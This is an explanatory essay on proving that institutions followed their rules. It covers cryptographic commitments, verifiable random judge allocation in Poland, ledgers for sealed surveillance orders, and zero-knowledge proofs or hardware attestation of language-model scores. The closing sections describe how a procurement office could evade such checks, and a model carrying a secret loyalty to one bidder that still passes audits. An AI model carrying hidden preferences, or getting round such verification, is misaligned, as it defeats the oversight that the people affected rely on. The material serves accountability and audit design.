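These rules deal mainly with the companies that make AI. The Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as someone who trains frontier models, which leaves out a public office that buys one. The contractor that adapts the model to the office's bids would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. California's voluntary assessments could in principle cover a system in use, but the office doesn't have to request one. An audit of the developer would also miss the office's system prompt, eligibility rules and log, all of which the manager can change without altering the model.

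A city could fill this gap by copying Gujarat's experiment. Suppose 20 of its offices use AI to make decisions and each pays €30,000 a year into a common fund. If an audit costs €25,000, the fund's €600,000 would cover one at every office and leave enough for a second auditor to repeat four of them, chosen at random. The city's audit body, not the offices, would choose the auditors by lot. For the procurement office, the fee would be 0.06% of the €50 million it spends each year.

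## Can an institution prove it followed its rules without revealing private data?

An institution can prove it followed its rules without revealing private data. The proof takes little computation when the rule is a simple formula, and much more when a language model makes the decision. Either kind of proof would help firm A, which lost a contract in the fictional procurement office and can't check the winner's score without seeing a competitor's bid. An independent examiner could look at the bid, but firm A would then have to trust the examiner.

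In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed replacing much of that trust with cryptography. An agency publishes sealed versions of its rule and data, then proves that each decision came from them. The paper's term for this goal is procedural regularity: the agency applied the same announced rules in every case. Publishing the source code doesn't achieve this, because people can still wonder whether the agency used that code in their case.

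### Sealing the rule

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Software combines a document with a secret random number and produces a short code, which the agency publishes. Nobody can work out the document from the code. The agency can later open the commitment by revealing the document and the random number, but it can't substitute a different document.

Committing to a rule in advance helps an agency that has good reason to keep the rule secret for now. A tax authority could commit in January to its method of choosing which returns to inspect. If a taxpayer later claims that an official designed the method to catch her, a court can demand the method and check whether the authority committed to it before she filed her return.

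But an agency could also seal a page of nonsense or destroy the random number. The court would know something was wrong but not what the agency was hiding. It could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. Kroll and colleagues would rather prevent the problem by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### Checking a score without seeing the bid

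The procurement office publishes its weights but keeps each firm's separate marks for price and quality confidential. In whole numbers, its rule is 6 × price + 4 × quality, which gives a total out of 1,000. Firm B's true marks are 70 for price and 85 for quality, so its total is 760, or 76 points.

In this toy commitment, the office multiplies a mark by 7, adds 13 times a secret number, and keeps the last three digits.

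| | Mark | Secret number | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 70 | 412 | 490 + 5,356 = 5,846 | 846 |
| Quality | 85 | 259 | 595 + 3,367 = 3,962 | 962 |

1. The office publishes 846 and 962 as soon as it has scored the bid.
2. When it announces the award, it publishes the total, 760. It also combines the two secret numbers using the same weights, 6 × 412 + 4 × 259 = 3,508, and publishes the last three digits, 508.
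3. Firm A applies the weights to the commitments: 6 × 846 + 4 × 962 = 8,924, which ends in 924.
4. Firm A then seals the announced total itself: 7 × 760 + 13 × 508 = 11,924, which also ends in 924. The total therefore follows from the sealed marks.

Firm A learns the total but not the individual marks. A price mark of 80 and a quality mark of 70 would also fit all the published numbers.

Suppose the manager claims that firm B scored 80 points. Firm A calculates 7 × 800 + 13 × 508 = 12,204, which ends in 204, so the claim fails. In the toy version, he could make the claim pass by publishing 948 instead of 508. Real commitments use far larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a feasible way to find such a substitute. A real proof would also have to show that both marks lie between 0 and 100.

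More general proofs can hide the rule as well. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the agency commits to its rule, the data in a case and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. Anyone can check that the agency used the same hidden rule in every case. The agency can also prove properties of a decision, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been reversed.

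### A draw that nobody can steer

An agency can rig a random choice by repeating the draw in private until it likes the result. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random numbers from one recorded starting number, the seed, so that anyone who knows the seed can replay the draw. The seed should combine numbers from several sources, so that no single party controls it.

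Suppose a court has 17 judges, numbered 0 to 16. In the morning it publishes a commitment to a secret number, 48,213. In the evening a public lottery draws 90,751. The court opens its commitment, and anyone can add the two numbers and divide by 17. The sum is 138,964 and the remainder is 6, so judge 6 gets the case. The court chose its number before it could know the lottery's, and the lottery's staff did not know the court's. If the court refuses to open its commitment, it should face a penalty and not simply get another draw, since it may have disliked the result.

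A court that can predict which judge comes next could still cheat by choosing the order in which it draws cases. It therefore has to fix the order of cases and the list of judges before anyone knows the seed.

False entries are harder to rule out. The US State Department runs a yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, and Kroll and colleagues found that nobody could reproduce its draw. Some winners risk reprisals from people who suspect that the United States uses the visas to reward its secret helpers. A provably random draw could help protect these winners, but the department could still add invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured.

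### How Poland chooses its judges

Poles have argued for years about whether judges are drawn honestly. Court presidents and heads of division used to decide who heard a case, which left room for abuse. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice introduced a system that draws judges at random, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Resort Bodnara ukrywa działania systemu*. In one version, described in *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej v111* (2021), the software forms a pool of the judges with the lowest "assignment cost", picks one using a random number from a hardware device, and adds the case to that judge's recorded workload.

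The ministry at first refused to disclose the algorithm. On 19 April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in a case over access to it, which *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna* discusses. The analyst Joanna Mazur reports in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the court treated the algorithm as public information because it determines who judges a case. The court left open whether the source code was also public. The ministry then published 46 pages describing the algorithm, according to the foundation Moje Państwo. An engineer at the foundation said the public would also need to see the inputs, such as the list of judges, and the source of randomness.

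The source code remained secret. Gazeta Prawna reports that Adam Bodnar called for its release while he was ombudsman but did not release it when he became justice minister. In *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, the campaign group Watchdog Polska announced an appeal against a lower court's ruling that the code was not public information.

Tomasz Zieliński, a computer specialist, tried to check the results instead. He obtained 10 million reports of past draws and wrote software to test whether judges' workloads changed as the rules required. He told Gazeta Prawna that the test could not show whether any single draw was fair. He gave up after the ministry told him to download new reports one at a time, although the system produces more than 10,000 a day.

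The deputy justice minister, Dariusz Mazur (2025), told parliament in March 2025 that anybody could verify a draw by looking up its report, and that the ministry had been releasing reports in bulk since October 2024. But a report only records which judge the system chose, and readers can't confirm that the random number was generated fairly. In a second answer that November, Mazur listed nine faults found since December 2023, none of them critical in his view. One update had caused the system to leave out absent judges when it divided up a colleague's caseload. He also said that a security audit, which included the source code, would end on 10 January 2026.

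The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union after a Warsaw court took 100 cases from one judge and had the system reassign them. Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE* reports that 56 of them went to Aneta Łazarska, one of 17 judges in the draw, when an equal split would have given her about six. Outsiders couldn't rule out manipulation, but the uneven split doesn't prove it, since the system is designed to favour judges with a low assignment cost.

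In March 2026 the court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, found that the published algorithm and draw reports made the system transparent enough without the source code. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, he objected to the step before the draw because, in his view, a court body must not be able to take cases away from a judge without fixed criteria or stated reasons.

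On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice accepted the newly drawn panel as an independent and impartial tribunal, even though the judge could not challenge the reassignment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). The newspaper adds that the court wants the random case-assignment system to rest on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

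Releasing the source code would show which judges belong in the pool and could expose bugs, but it would not let anyone check whether a particular draw was honest, because nobody can repeat the output of a hardware generator. The ministry could make each draw checkable by committing to its inputs and adding a public random number to the seed. However, this would protect only the seats that the system fills. Gazeta Prawna's *Audyt Systemu Losowego Przydziału Spraw zakończy się w styczniu* (2025) reports that a rule of November 2025 let heads of division choose two members of a three-judge panel without a draw. The Constitutional Tribunal found the rule unconstitutional within two weeks.

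### Accounting for secret surveillance

American judges can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data and keep the order sealed so that the suspect doesn't find out. Courts often forget to unseal these orders, and the public can't tell how many there are. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes tracking these orders with a public ledger that nobody can edit.

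| Who | What they publish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its seal expires | The suspect and the data sought |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request, and a proof that it matches a judge's order | The request |
| Company | A commitment to its reply, and a proof that the reply complies with the order | The data |
| All the courts together | Totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google | Each judge's own figures |

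When a seal expires, anyone can demand the order and check it against the commitment. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without revealing which.

The courts calculate the totals from figures that each judge has split into parts. For example, a judge who issued seven orders picks twelve random-looking numbers that add up to seven and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts. These courts then combine the numbers they receive from all the judges. Each judge's figure stays secret unless all twelve courts are compromised.

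Frankle and colleagues tested the design on one 16-core computer. Producing a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. Each proof was 287 bytes, not counting the commitments it referred to. The appeal courts' part of the system added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number of orders was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests.

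This overhead would be small for a court system. The proofs were also simple, since they showed only that two sealed documents shared a piece of information, such as an email address. They did not show that the judge had good grounds for the order.

The design would have hindered a Brooklyn prosecutor who, according to press reports that Frankle and colleagues cite, forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof without a real order on the ledger. But an agency and a company that worked together could bypass the ledger. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to catch this when the data is used as evidence, which won't help if the agency never uses it in court.

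### Proving what a language model calculated

The same mathematics can prove that a particular model produced a particular score. The supplier of the model commits to its weights, runs the model on a bid, and proves that those weights produce the published score. Firm A could then check firm B's score without seeing B's bid or the supplier's model.

Proofs are harder to produce for a language model because it does so much arithmetic. The proof of firm B's total covered two multiplications and an addition, whereas a language model performs billions of operations for every word it reads. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, compared with about a second to run the pass itself. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters.

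At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 5,000 bids would take 1,250 hours of computing a year. If a suitable chip costs €2 an hour to rent, that is €2,500, which the office could easily afford. Proofs for a larger model or a long bid would cost more. The open model Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion parameters, though it uses only a small part of them for each word.

The office could save money by sealing everything at the time of the decision and producing proofs only when someone appeals. With 800 appeals a year and two scores to prove in each, the computing time would fall to 400 hours a year.

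These proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so engineers have to convert the model first. The converted version may occasionally give a different answer from the original, so the auditor has to examine the converted version.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the model

Attestation by trusted hardware is much faster. A chip runs the model in a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's help. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, this protection slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7%.

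| | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | About 15 minutes per score for a 13-billion-parameter model | A few per cent |
| Model size | Limited by proving time | Limited by the memory of the protected chips |
| What bidders must trust | The mathematics and the proof software | The chip's maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine |

Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection. Some attacks used flaws in the chips' design, which manufacturers could often fix with updates. In 2025, several teams got past the protection by attaching cheap equipment to the memory of servers with Intel or AMD processors. Some teams extracted signing keys, which would let an attacker forge proof that the chip had run software it never ran.

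Such attacks require access to the machine, so they are a bigger worry in the procurement office than on a server rented from a large cloud company. The manager, whom the bidders distrust, may have the key to the server room. The office could put the machine in a data centre that neither it nor any bidder controls. It could also attach an attestation to every score and produce the slower proof on appeal.

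### Is this the model that the auditor examined?

Either method can connect an audit to the office's daily work. The auditor examines the model's weights, the system prompt and the scoring software, and publishes one fingerprint (a hash or commitment) of all three. Every award must then come with a proof or attestation that refers to the same fingerprint. If the manager changes the scoring weights in the prompt to 50/50, the fingerprint changes. He also can't show the auditor one model and use another for real bids, because the real awards would carry the wrong fingerprint.

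The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the score. If the approved software reads its prompt from a separate file that the fingerprint doesn't cover, the manager can edit the file and every check will still succeed.

A model's scores can vary randomly from run to run, so the manager could also cheat by scoring firm B's bid ten times and publishing a valid proof of the best result. To prevent this, the office could derive the random seed for each bid from a public draw held after bidding closes, and prove that it used that seed.

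Updates make this arrangement harder to follow. Kroll and colleagues describe American voting machines that had to be certified, but officials often ran newer, uncertified software to get bug fixes or new features. The procurement office would be tempted to do the same if its supplier fixed a serious fault and the auditor needed a month to approve the new version.

### Valid proofs of bad decisions

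A proof that an institution followed its rule does not show that the rule is just or lawful. Australia's welfare department could have proved that every Robodebt notice followed from its averaging formula, and the debts would still have been unlawful. Such proofs might have made the scheme harder to challenge if courts had taken them as evidence that the debts were correct.

Like a tamper-evident log, the proof does not show that its input is correct. The manager could raise firm B's quality mark to 95 before the office seals it, and the total of 80 would then pass every check.

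A model with a secret loyalty to firm B would also produce valid proofs, because its preference is part of the weights that the auditor approved. Besides a proof of the score, the office could require, for example, a proof that the bid would have received the same score under a different firm's name. This would double the computing time and, like rescoring old bids with the names changed, would miss a loyalty that depends on something other than the name.
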